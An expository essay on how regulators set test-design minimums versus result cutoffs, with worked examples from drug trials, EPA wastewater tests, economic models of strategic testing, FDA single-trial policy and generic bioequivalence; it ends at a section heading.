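# Regulating Test Design versus Regulating Test Outcomes

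## What the two kinds of rule fix and what they leave to the applicant

Many regulators base approval on tests that the applicant runs or pays for, rather than testing products themselves. A drug company runs its own clinical trials, a treatment plant pays a laboratory to check its wastewater, and the large AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities before release. The regulator writes the rules that determine when the results count.

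A regulator can set a design minimum, a result cutoff, or both. A design minimum governs how the applicant builds the test. For example, it might require at least 300 patients or at least 50 sampling sites, whatever the result. Under a result cutoff, the regulator approves the product if the reported figure meets a set threshold and refuses it otherwise. The choice of rule matters because the applicant wants one particular answer and makes every decision that the rules do not settle.

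Suppose a manufacturer must show that its product fails at most 1% of the time, but the product really fails 2% of the time. If the regulator approves it, that is a wrongful clearance, meaning the approval of a product that has the hazard the test is meant to find.

### The measured value and its worst plausible value

The simplest result cutoff is a point cutoff, which applies to the measured value and ignores its uncertainty. Here it would be "at most 1% observed failures". With 50 trials, a single failure is already 2%, so the manufacturer needs zero failures. A product that works 98% of the time passes all 50 trials with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 500 trials, the manufacturer may have up to five failures. The same product will fail ten times on average, and it has only about a 7% chance of failing five times or fewer. The manufacturer can therefore make a wrongful clearance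 more than five times as likely by running 50 trials instead of 500, and running only ten raises the chance to 82%.

A measured failure rate is an estimate, and another batch of trials would give a somewhat different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of plausible values around the measured one. The usual level is 95%. As *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* explains, this means that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. More trials make the interval narrower.

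When n trials produce no failures, the upper end of the interval is the failure rate p at which that result would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut: after n operations without a complication, the true risk may still be as high as 3/n. Fifty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 6%, six times the manufacturer's limit.

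An interval cutoff applies to the unfavourable end of the interval, so imprecision counts against the applicant. If the regulator requires the 95% upper bound to be below 1%, a product with no failures needs 299 trials to pass, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for safety tests of AI models. The product that fails 2% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. With 298 or fewer trials, no result passes, so an interval cutoff sets a minimum sample size even if the rule doesn't state one.

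A good product, one that fails 0.1% of the time, gets through 299 trials without a failure only about 74% of the time, so about a quarter of honest manufacturers with such products would fail the test. They can instead run a larger test that allows a few failures and still keeps the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%.

| Trials | Failures allowed | True rate 0.1%: passes | True rate exactly 1%: passes | True rate 2%: passes |
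|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 5.0% | 0.24% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 5.0% | 0.08% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 5.0% | 0.03% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 5.0% | 0.01% |

The good product's chance of passing rises down the table and the bad product's falls, while a product exactly at the limit stays at 5% however much the manufacturer spends. This rule gives the manufacturer of the good product a reason to test more, whereas the point cutoff gave the manufacturer of the bad product a reason to test less. Economists have modelled how far applicants act on such incentives, which depends on what trials cost and what approval is worth.

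### Benefit tests and hazard tests

In a benefit test, the applicant must show that an effect exists, such as a drug lowering blood pressure. In a hazard test, the applicant hopes to show that a harm, a difference or a dangerous capability is absent. The same sloppiness has opposite consequences in the two tests because of its effect on power, the probability that a test detects an effect or hazard of a stated size when it is present.

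In *Relevant significance?* (2025), the statistician Stephen Senn explains the usual sample-size calculation for a benefit test. A result is statistically significant if the measured effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measurement. For a trial to reach significance 80% of the time, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors above zero (1.96 plus 0.84). The company therefore recruits enough patients to bring the standard error down to the hoped-for effect divided by 2.8. If it recruits only a quarter of them, the standard error doubles, and a drug that has the hoped-for effect reaches significance only about 29% of the time. A useless drug passes about 2.5% of the time in either trial, so a company that recruits too few patients for a benefit test mostly reduces its own chance of success.

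Suppose the regulator applies the same logic to the failing product and refuses approval only if the trials show significantly more than 1% failures. In 50 trials, it takes three failures to reach significance, and the product is approved about 92% of the time. In 500 trials, it takes ten, and the product is approved about 46% of the time. Refusing the product 80% of the time (80% power) would take roughly 900 trials, and a manufacturer with doubts about its product has no reason to run that many voluntarily.

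Scientists with no product to sell make the same mistake. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) looked at 15 findings of "no effect" from a large project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The project had counted 11 of them as successfully replicated because neither the original experiment nor the repeat found a significant effect. Pawel and colleagues point out that a researcher can nearly always meet that standard by running a small enough study. When they instead required the confidence intervals of both studies to lie within a generous margin around zero, four of the 15 passed and the other 11 were inconclusive.

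The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem in wastewater testing. Laboratories put water fleas, minnows or algae into a discharger's effluent and into clean control water, then compare how well they survive, grow and reproduce. The traditional analysis presumed the effluent was harmless until the data showed otherwise. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) warns that under this approach a very precise test could fail an effluent over a trivial difference, while a very imprecise one could miss a large difference and let toxic effluent pass.

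EPA's alternative presumes that the effluent is toxic. For the longer-term tests, the analyst takes the average response in the effluent, subtracts 75% of the average response in the control water, and divides by the standard error. The effluent passes only if the quotient exceeds a critical value. Scattered results or too few replicates enlarge the divisor, which can make the discharger fail. This amounts to an interval cutoff, and it reverses the discharger's incentive. EPA's *Module 6* (2024), a training course, tells dischargers that if their effluent is not toxic, higher-quality data can only help them. Other fields have also reversed the presumption. *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* has analysts of field studies assume at the start that the pesticide does harm. *The use of statistical tools in field testing* recommends the approach for genetically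 modified crops because it makes whoever wants to demonstrate safety responsible for running experiments with enough statistical power.

Reversing the presumption does not make a rule stricter in every respect. EPA accepts a chance of between 5% and 25%, depending on the species and the method, that an effluent exactly at the threshold will pass. An effluent with a small but real effect, which a precise laboratory would have flagged under the old analysis, can now pass. In August 2025 a California appeal court barred the new analysis from federal discharge permits. The law blog CEQA Developments' *Fifth District Holds State Water Board's Adoption of Regulations Requiring New Test* (2025) reports that the court did so partly because many samples that are toxic by the federally approved criteria would not be toxic by the new one. That November the California Supreme Court agreed to review the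 question, according to the law firm GMSR's *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025). Reversing the presumption determines who bears the consequences of imprecision, but how strict the rule is depends on where the regulator sets the threshold and how sure it wants to be.

### Tests that are too gentle

An interval cutoff deals with random error, but it does much less about a test that could not have found the hazard.

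In a non-inferiority drug trial, a company tries to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an old one, and regulators apply a cutoff to the confidence interval for the difference. Schumi and Wittes write in *Through the looking glass* (2011) that such trials still "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial with botched randomisation, in which half of each group ends up on the new drug and half on the old. The groups are then alike, so the measured difference is close to zero and the new drug very probably passes, however bad it is. Enrolling more patients would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

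The European Medicines Agency (EMA) calls this ability to detect a difference assay sensitivity. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the agency notes that a lack of assay sensitivity makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This raises the probability of a false finding of "no worse" or "equivalent", but not of a false finding of "better", so the asymmetry between hazard and benefit tests remains after the switch to intervals.

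Suppose the manufacturer of the failing product runs its trials under mild conditions that provoke failures only a tenth as often as real use does. The product then fails in 0.2% of laboratory trials, and its chance of completing 299 trials without a failure is 55%, compared with 0.2% under realistic conditions. Under conditions this mild, a larger sample makes wrongful clearance more likely, because the chance of passing rises to about 93% in the 773-trial version with three failures allowed.

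Part of what is missing here is coverage, meaning the share of relevant people, sites, conditions or tasks that the test includes (not the statistical coverage of a confidence interval). A confidence interval applies only to the conditions that the applicant sampled. Kaur states formally that, for AI models, a clean record on one collection of requests places no upper limit on the failure rate over a different collection unless something links the two. The regulator can address this with a design minimum that names the conditions the test must include. It can also require a positive control, a case known to have the hazard, to check that the test catches it. In drug trials, a placebo group serves a similar purpose. If an old drug that beat the placebo in earlier trials fails to do so in the new trial, the new trial was probably too insensitive to compare treatments.

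### What each rule leaves open

A design minimum on its own produces information but does not determine the regulator's decision. Suppose the regulator requires 900 trials and nothing else. The manufacturer runs them, records 18 failures, and reports a failure rate of 2%, with a confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. These results show that the product very probably exceeds the limit, but no rule obliges the regulator to refuse it.

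Adding a cutoff to a design minimum takes some care, because each changes what the other achieves. Senn shows this with the benefit trial that has 80% power. Suppose the regulator also requires the measured effect to be at least as large as the effect the company used to plan the trial. A drug with exactly that effect will measure below it half the time, so its chance of success falls from 80% to 50%. If the regulator requires the whole confidence interval to be above the planned effect, the chance falls to 2.5%. Senn's remedy is to set the cutoff below the planned effect, at about 70% of it in this case.

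A cutoff on its own lets the applicant choose the test's size (subject to the implicit minimum if it is an interval cutoff), its content, and the number of attempts. The number of attempts is the hardest of these for the regulator to see. A product that fails exactly 1% of the time passes the 299-trial test about 5% of the time, which is the error rate the regulator accepted. If the manufacturer runs the test fourteen times and submits only the best run, without disclosing the others, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 51%. The regulator then sees an accurate report of 299 trials without a failure.

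The manufacturer can also abandon each attempt at the first failure and start again. A product exactly at the limit then needs about 1,900 trials on average to produce 299 clean ones in a row, and the product that fails 2% of the time needs about 21,000. Those numbers would be far too large for a clinical trial, but they may be feasible where software runs the trials. In a milder version that looks almost respectable, the manufacturer plans for 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 as though it had always meant to allow one. For the product at the limit, that raises the chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

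A regulator who knows of fourteen attempts can correct for them, for instance by requiring 561 clean trials in a run instead of 299, but it cannot correct for attempts it never hears about. Drug manufacturers call retesting until a product passes "testing into compliance", a phrase that Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) links to a 1993 court case against Barr Laboratories. A similar practice exists in AI, though the aim was a high ranking rather than an approval. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private model variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's practices let a few companies test variants privately and disclose only the scores they liked.

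Dropping data can raise the chance of passing as much as repeating the test. If the manufacturer finds a reason to exclude a single failure, such as the operator mishandling the unit, the product at the limit passes the 299-trial test about 20% of the time, roughly as often as it would with four or five secret repeats. Exclusion is hard to regulate because it is sometimes defensible. Many statisticians prefer to analyse non-inferiority trials without the patients who did not follow their assigned treatment, arguing that such patients blur the difference between the drugs. Schumi and Wittes disagree and prefer a well-run trial that counts every patient. EMA now also wants companies to include all randomised patients as a rule.

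Bias can also enter in the write-up. "P-hacking" is the practice of adjusting an analysis until a significant result appears. In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) coined "reverse P-hacking" for adjusting it until the result is not significant. They studied experiments in which researchers assign subjects to groups at random and then check that the groups do not differ at the outset. Chance alone should make 5% of those checks significant, but researchers would prefer none to be, and Chuard and colleagues found evidence of this preference. An applicant in a hazard test also prefers a nonsignificant result, and has more money at stake.

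The applicant's levers, then, are these:

- Size: how many trials, patients or samples the test includes, and how many of them are truly independent of one another.
- Content: which people, sites, conditions or tasks go into the test, and which stay out.
- Effort: how hard the testers try to bring the hazard out. For AI models the term is elicitation, the work of drawing out the best performance a model can give.
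- Repetition: how many times the applicant runs the test, and when it stops.
- Exclusion of data: which failures, patients or samples the applicant removes before it calculates the result.
- Reporting: which runs, figures and comparisons reach the regulator.

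## How applicants respond to each rule in economic models

Economists usually treat approval as a game in which the regulator announces a rule and the applicant then picks the test that suits it best under that rule. Many of these models build on *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow imagined a prosecutor deciding what investigation to carry out before facing a judge. *Designing persuasive experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026) replaces the prosecutor with a drug company and the judge with a regulator.

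The applicant and the regulator start with the same estimate of how likely the product is to be safe. The applicant proposes a test, and the regulator sees both its design and its result. The regulator then updates its estimate and approves the product if the probability of safety has reached a set level. This rule is a result cutoff applied to a probability instead of a measured value. The applicant controls only the test's design and cannot lie about the result or hide it.

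### A test built to pass

Suppose 30% of products are safe and the regulator approves any product that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, it would refuse everything, and with a perfect test it would approve the 30% that are safe. The applicant can win more approvals with a less accurate test that passes every safe product and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Of every 100 products, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones would pass. A product that passes then has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval, so the regulator approves 60% of products.

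The regulator knows that half of what it approves is unsafe, so it has not been deceived. If it counts each safe approval as a gain of one and each unsafe approval as a loss of one (the valuation that makes 50% the right cutoff), its balance is 30 − 30 = 0, the same as if it had refused everything. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) proves more generally that an experimenter can rationally prefer a less informative experiment when somebody else applies a fixed rule to the data.

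A design minimum could also require the test to detect at least 80% of unsafe products. At most 14 of the 70 unsafe products can then pass, and approvals fall to 44%. The regulator could achieve the same result by raising the cutoff instead. If a share s of products is safe and the cutoff is c, the applicant's best test passes unsafe products at the rate s(1 − c) / (c(1 − s)), and total approvals are s/c. Setting c to 30/44, or about 68%, lowers the pass rate for unsafe products to 20%, so the two rules are interchangeable in this model when 30% of products are safe.

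That holds only while the share of safe products stays at 30%. The table shows the same rules' results at other shares. Each cell gives the percentage of products approved, then the percentage of approved products that are unsafe. The regulator always refuses a product that fails the test, and under "minimum alone" it approves every product that passes.

| Safe products | 50% cutoff | 68% cutoff | 80% detection minimum alone | 50% cutoff plus 80% minimum |
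|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20%; 50% unsafe | 15%; 32% unsafe | 28%; 64% unsafe | 20%; 50% unsafe |
| 30% | 60%; 50% unsafe | 44%; 32% unsafe | 44%; 32% unsafe | 44%; 32% unsafe |
| 60% | 100%; 40% unsafe | 88%; 32% unsafe | 68%; 12% unsafe | 68%; 12% unsafe |

If 60% of products are safe, the 50% cutoff requires no test, because the regulator's starting estimate is already above it. The applicant submits nothing informative and the regulator approves everything. The design minimum would still require an informative test. If only 10% of products are safe, a test that catches 80% of unsafe products passes 18 of every 100 products that are unsafe and 10 that are safe, so the minimum alone clears mostly unsafe products. The cutoff prevents this by requiring the applicant to build a stricter test when few products are safe. A regulator that doesn't know the share of safe products, or that faces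 several kinds of product with different shares, has good reason to use both rules, because the stricter one then applies in each case.

The detection minimum has a loophole, which the table excludes by assuming that the regulator refuses every product that fails. Suppose that 60% of products are safe and the applicant designs a test that fails 80% of unsafe products and 54% of safe ones. This test satisfies the detection requirement. But a product that fails it still has a slightly better than even chance of being safe, so a regulator that follows only the 50% cutoff approves the products that fail as well as those that pass. A detection minimum therefore also needs either a limit on false alarms or a rule that products that fail are refused.

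### Hidden designs and private knowledge

These results assume that the regulator can inspect the test. If it sees only the result, the applicant can submit a test that every product passes. When 30% of products are safe, a regulator that trusted every pass would approve 70 unsafe products in every 100. A regulator that anticipated this would learn nothing from a pass, keep its estimate at 30% and reject every product, including the safe ones. Applicants would also lose, because their approval rate would fall from 60% to zero, so they might prefer to have the test inspected.

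When no one can check a test's design, neither rule solves the problem by itself. A design minimum cannot be enforced, and a higher cutoff does not help a regulator that cannot work out what a pass implies. Much of the modelling omits this case. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier models in which the party running a randomised trial takes a hidden action that affects the outcome, but excludes such actions from its own model.

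Applicants also tend to know more about their products than regulators do. A company that knows its product is safe gains nothing from a test that unsafe products can also pass. If severe tests were free and safe products always passed them, every such company could choose one, and the regulator could start to treat a lenient test as a sign that the product is unsafe. But real tests cost money and good products sometimes fail by chance, so a company that chooses a lenient or small test may have something to hide or may just have a small budget.

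### The smallest sample the rules allow

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a company that knows its product's true success rate, which the regulator does not. The company pays a fixed cost to enter and a constant amount per trial, and it earns a fixed revenue if the regulator approves the product. The regulator approves if the observed success rate is significantly above a baseline, such as the success rate of existing products. The company decides whether to enter and, if so, how many trials to run within the permitted range.

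Write b for the baseline, m for the true success rate and n for the number of trials. The chance of approval is approximately

1 − Φ( [z√(b(1 − b)) − (m − b)√n] / √(m(1 − m)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% significance cutoff. If the product is worse than the baseline, m − b is negative, so the expression inside Φ grows with n and the chance of approval shrinks. Costs rise with n too. Every extra trial is then a loss twice over, and the company picks the smallest sample allowed. If the product is better than the baseline, extra trials raise its chances, and the company weighs that gain against the cost.

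Companies with bad products therefore always run the smallest test a size minimum allows, whereas companies with good ones may run a larger test anyway. With a baseline of 50%, the table compares a bad product that succeeds 45% of the time with a good one that succeeds 55% of the time. For contrast, it also includes a point cutoff, under which the regulator approves any product with at least 50% observed successes.

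| Trials | Significance cutoff: bad product passes | Significance cutoff: good product passes | Point cutoff: bad product passes | Point cutoff: good product passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6% | 12% | 31% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 26% | 18% | 87% |
| 400 | 0.01% | 64% | 2.5% | 98% |

How much a minimum sample size helps depends heavily on the cutoff used with it. Under the significance cutoff, which works like an interval cutoff, the bad product gains only a little from a small sample, because even with no minimum it could hardly pass more than 5% of the time. At 25 trials its exact chance is closer to 0.6%, since whole numbers of successes cannot match the 5% level precisely. Raising the minimum from 25 trials to 400 therefore does little in absolute terms to keep bad products out, and it makes the test more expensive for everyone. Under the point cutoff, the same increase cuts the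 bad product's chance of passing from 31% to 2.5%.

The result rests on strong assumptions: the trials are independent and equally realistic, and the company reports all of them, submits once, and cares only about expected profit. The model also assumes that the company knows its product's success rate exactly, which few companies do before running the trials.

Patil and Salant (2024), in *Optimal sample sizes and statistical decision rules*, drop that last assumption. Their applicant has only a rough idea of the success rate, represented by a probability distribution. It chooses only the number of trials, so it cannot tune the test until a pass means exactly 50%, as the applicant in the persuasion model can. The decision maker acts if the estimated success rate reaches a threshold t. For the estimates the paper focuses on, the expected value equals the observed success rate, so this rule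 is a point cutoff.

If the applicant thinks low success rates are more likely than high ones, its best sample size is 1/t, rounded down, where t is the threshold. This is the largest number of trials at which a single success is enough. With a threshold of 30% it runs three trials, and with any threshold above 50% it runs one. An applicant that thinks high rates are more likely may also keep the test small. If its distribution rises at a slowing pace and the threshold is above 50%, it picks the largest odd number of trials that does not exceed 1/(2t − 1), so that a simple majority of successes is enough. At a threshold of 60%, it runs five trials and needs three successes.

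Trials are free in this version of the model, so applicants don't choose small samples to save money. They choose them because noisier results give a product below the threshold a better chance of passing. A product that succeeds 40% of the time clears a 60% threshold in 40% of one-trial tests and 32% of five-trial tests, but almost never in a test of 100. Regulators who set a cutoff for the observed success rate without a minimum sample size should expect very small tests, even from applicants who have ample money and don't know that their product is weak.

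### Cutoffs as deterrents

A cutoff can also deter applicants from submitting bad products for testing. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives the cutoff that does this. A useless product passes a test at significance level α with probability α. If approval is worth B to the applicant and the trial costs C, the applicant expects to gain αB − C, which is negative whenever α is below C/B. Setting the level at C/B therefore screens out every applicant the regulator would not want. Tetenov estimates this ratio at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large late-stage trial that usually precedes approval of a drug. Drug regulators use much stricter levels.

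Whether a test deters companies with useless drugs depends on how much approval is worth. Bates and colleagues consider a trial that costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of passing a useless drug. If approval brings $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million and runs it. If the trial has 80% power and 20 useless drugs are tested for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. Cutting the chance of passing a useless drug to 0.5% would make the trial unprofitable for these companies again.

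A design minimum strengthens a cutoff by making each trial more expensive. If approval is worth $1 billion and the required trial costs $20 million instead of $10 million, a significance level of 2% is strict enough to deter a company from testing a product it knows is ineffective, where 1% was needed before. Repeating trials secretly doesn't weaken the deterrent as long as each attempt costs the full price, because each one still loses money on average. Cheap tests require a much stricter cutoff. If a test costs $100,000 and approval is worth $1 billion, the level would have to be 0.01%.

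When the null hypothesis of a hazard test is that the product is harmless, the test's statistical power determines how well it deters applicants with harmful products. With 80% power, a harmful product passes 20% of the time, so an applicant can expect to profit from submitting one unless the test costs more than a fifth of what approval is worth.

The argument is weakest for applicants who are unsure whether their product works. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, model companies that know only the probability that it does. With the same $10 million trial, a $1 billion prize, a 0.5% significance level and 80% power, a company that cares only about expected profit will enter if it thinks its drug has at least a 0.63% chance of working. About half the approved drugs from companies at that threshold would be useless, even though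 no company that knew its drug was useless would have entered. Shi and colleagues also allow for risk aversion, which makes companies with poor prospects more reluctant to enter but, as Bates and colleagues note, may also deter some with effective products.

Deterring good products is itself a harm. Hossain and colleagues define a critical significance level at which a company whose product only equals the baseline would just break even. Below that level no bad product enters, so tightening the cutoff further only drives out good products with small markets. They use public figures on drug costs and revenues to estimate that the critical level for a cancer drug earning about $5 billion is between 10% and 20%, and conclude that regulators who want cheaper drugs should accept looser cutoffs.

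That conclusion depends on how Hossain and colleagues count costs. Their fixed cost for cancer drugs, a median of about $650 million, includes research and development, most of which a company has already spent by the time it plans its final trial. Adusumilli and Vemulapati treat such fixed costs as essentially sunk. A trial of 300 patients at roughly $130,000 each costs $39 million, which is 0.8% of $5 billion. Deterring a company that has already spent its research money would therefore require a far stricter cutoff than the one Hossain and colleagues recommend.

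Two other proposals try to deter applications for useless products without losing worthwhile ones. Bates and colleagues would replace yes-or-no approval with a licence that caps the company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. The caps are set so that a company cannot expect a useless product to earn back more than its trial cost. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that the regulator refund part of the testing cost, but only on approval, so that little of the money goes to products that don't work. The applicant tests in stages and may stop at any stage. The regulator multiplies together the evidence from each stage and approves once the result passes a fixed threshold, which keeps the false approval rate below a chosen limit whenever the applicant stops. In simulations based on antibiotic development,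 the scheme raised social benefit by more than 35% over a standard trial. It assumes that the regulator sees every stage.

### Regulating expected welfare

Adusumilli and Vemulapati propose that the regulator set a minimum expected benefit for trial designs, averaged over everything the trial might find, instead of regulating power or the significance level. The applicant can then choose the cheapest or most favourable design that meets the minimum. The regulator doesn't need information about the applicant's costs or profits, which it could not verify.

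In the earlier example, welfare can be measured as safe approvals minus unsafe approvals per 100 products. With 30 safe products, the 80% detection minimum produces welfare of 30 − 14 = 16, and a welfare floor of 16 would lead the applicant to the same test. But the right floor also depends on the starting share of safe products. With 60 safe products, approving everything without testing yields 60 − 40 = 20, so a floor of 16 would require no test. With ten safe products, even a perfect test yields only ten, so no design could meet that floor. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest setting the floor at the welfare that a conventional randomised trial would deliver from the same starting beliefs. This adjusts the floor to the starting share, provided both sides agree on those beliefs.

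The full model concerns a trial that compares a new treatment with a control and can stop at any time. Without a floor, the applicant would stop as soon as the estimated benefit rose above zero, and the public could end up worse off than under a conventional trial of fixed size. A floor limits the applicant's ability to steer the trial towards approval but doesn't eliminate it. The applicant still needs stronger evidence to give up than to stop and claim success, and after a certain point it stops as soon as the estimate turns positive.

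Some of what the applicant wants is harmless, however. Both sides want precise information for their money, so whatever their goals, it is best to divide patients between the treatments in proportion to how much outcomes vary in each group. In simulations calibrated to past clinical trials, designs of this kind needed over 48% fewer patients on average than conventional trials that achieved the same welfare, saving companies nearly $6 million.

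The weak point is the shared starting belief. Adusumilli and Vemulapati note that, under draft US guidance on Bayesian trials, a company might estimate it from its own mid-stage trial. An applicant that can make those earlier results look better can reduce the testing required under the floor, much as the 50% cutoff had no effect when 60% of products were safe.

### Two trials or one stricter trial

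The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to choose between a design rule and a result rule for evidence that a drug works. For decades it generally expected two successful trials, each significant at the one-sided 2.5% level. A useless drug passes both with probability 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.0625%. In theory, one trial at the 0.0625% level gives the same protection against approving a useless drug.

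A single trial at the stricter significance level also needs fewer patients than two trials. Berry Consultants' *The Rumored Shift to a One-Trial Standard for FDA Substantial Evidence* (2026) puts the reduction at about 20%, and the usual sample-size formula gives about the same figure. Two trials with 90% power each have an 81% chance of both succeeding, and their combined size is proportional to 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)², or about 21. The size of a single trial with 81% power at the stricter level is proportional to (3.23 + 0.88)², or about 17.

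One trial at the 0.0625% level is no longer equivalent to two at 2.5% if trials can go wrong for reasons other than chance. Suppose each trial has a 5% risk of a flaw that makes a useless drug pass, for example because patients work out which treatment they are on and report accordingly. The single trial then passes a useless drug about 5.1% of the time, nearly always because of the flaw. Two trials with independent flaws both pass it only 0.54% of the time. Requiring the second trial therefore cuts the risk more than ninefold, while making the single trial's significance level even stricter would barely reduce it.

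But this advantage depends on the two trials being independent. If both use the same faulty endpoint or the same outdated comparison drug, the flaw affects both and the figure returns to about 5.1%. A rule that only counts trials does not ensure independence, and FDA's 2026 draft guidance accepts that multiple trials may have identical designs. Berry Consultants object to splitting one programme into two identical trials and would rather pool the data. They concede that two trials can cover more kinds of patients, places and accompanying treatments, which a single narrow trial cannot do at any significance level.

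In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that FDA would normally accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", instead of two trials. Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, results in a related disease, or data on similar drugs. Makary was then FDA's commissioner, and Prasad headed its centre for biological products. The law had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, and single trials already supported most cancer drug approvals.

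Prasad and Makary accept that the false positive rate for inert substances is 250 in 10,000 with one trial and six in 10,000 with two. They reply that companies no longer test inert substances at random, and that two, three or even four trials can mislead if the control group is substandard or the endpoints are dubious. This is a fair point about flaws the trials share, but it does not address independent flaws. They expect reviewers to examine the single trial more closely, and they reserve the right to require a second if the drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is short-term or a stand-in for real benefit, or the trial has some deficiency. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

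FDA gave the details in June in a non-binding draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), with comments due by 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The draft describes two ways to rely on a single trial, rather than replacing the second trial with a 0.0625% cutoff. A company can pair an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from trials in related diseases or of related drugs, or it can pair early-phase evidence with a "highly persuasive" trial. The highly persuasive trial should typically have ample power, many sites, a representative population, a meaningful endpoint such as death or irreversible illness, and little missing data. Much of that list concerns design, so FDA has relaxed one design minimum (the number of trials) while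 spelling out many softer ones.

The draft says that the right significance level depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial, and warns that 2.5% may be too lenient when that probability is low. This is the starting-share problem from the persuasion model. If one in ten drugs entering such trials works and the trials have 90% power, 20% of the drugs approved on a single trial at 2.5% will be useless. If half of the drugs entering trials work, the figure is 2.7%. Good confirmatory evidence can in effect move a drug from the first group to the second, which is the best argument for the new policy. The policy also makes the required strictness negotiable, and the company supplies much of the evidence FDA will use to judge how plausible the drug was.

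The change also weakens deterrence. At a 2.5% level, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to profit from a trial if approval is worth more than 40 times the trial's cost. Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so approval would have to be worth more than $1.2 billion to $6 billion, depending on the trial. If the rule required two trials at 2.5%, or one at 0.0625%, approval would have to be worth about 1,600 times the cost of a trial.

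## Generic drugs: from a power requirement to an interval cutoff

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug already on the market. Its maker gives both products to a small group of volunteers, usually healthy, and compares how much of the drug reaches their blood and how quickly. If the two products match closely enough, they are "bioequivalent", and the maker can rely on the trials that showed the original works instead of repeating them.

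Researchers take a series of blood samples from each volunteer and plot the drug's concentration against time. The area under this curve shows how much of the drug the body absorbed, and the height of the peak reflects how fast. In the usual design, a crossover study, each volunteer takes both products in random order with a break in between, so the analyst can compare each person's two results.

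This is a hazard test, because the maker hopes to find no difference. A generic that delivers too little of the drug may not work, and one that delivers too much may be toxic. Under US law, the rate and extent of a generic's absorption must "not show a significant difference" from the original's, according to the definition in FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026). A maker who took this to mean statistical significance could test four volunteers, too few to reliably detect a difference, and claim that the generic had passed.

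### The power approach

FDA's early safeguard against this was a power requirement. Schütz (2019), in *History lessons*, traces it to a workshop in December 1971. It became known as the "80/20 rule" or the "power approach", and it worked as follows:

1. The analyst tests the hypothesis that the two products have exactly the same average, at the 5% significance level. If the difference is significant, the generic fails.
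2. If it is not significant, the analyst estimates the study's power to detect a true difference of 20%, using the scatter in the study's own data.
3. If the estimated power is at least 80%, the generic passes. Otherwise the study is too weak to count.

The reasoning seems sound. A study with 80% power would probably have detected a 20% difference if there had been one, so not detecting one is evidence that the products are similar. In practice, the power requirement caps the standard error of the measured difference.

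### Two one-sided tests

The rule that replaced the power approach presumes that the products differ too much until the data show otherwise. Suppose a difference of 20 units in either direction is the limit. The maker must reject two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the generic's average is at least 20 units below the original's, and that it is at least 20 units above. If D is the measured difference, SE its standard error and t the critical value for a one-sided 5% test, the generic passes when

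(D + 20) / SE ≥ t and (20 − D) / SE ≥ t.

Rearranging gives D − t × SE ≥ −20 and D + t × SE ≤ 20. The two expressions on the left are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, so this is an interval cutoff with a limit at each end, and the generic passes if the whole interval lies between −20 and 20.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has its own 5% test. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (Li, Sinks and colleagues, 2023) explains why the two error rates don't add up to 10%. A generic has to pass both tests, and one that is too weak can do so only by wrongly passing the test for weakness, which happens at most 5% of the time. Using the interval in place of the two tests requires "equal tails", with 5% left out at each end.

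Statisticians call this equivalence testing. It applies whenever someone wants a finding of no difference to count in their favor, including in trials of whether an AI model helps people do dangerous things and under the EU's rule on AI models that are "similarly safe" to earlier ones.

### Schuirmann's comparison

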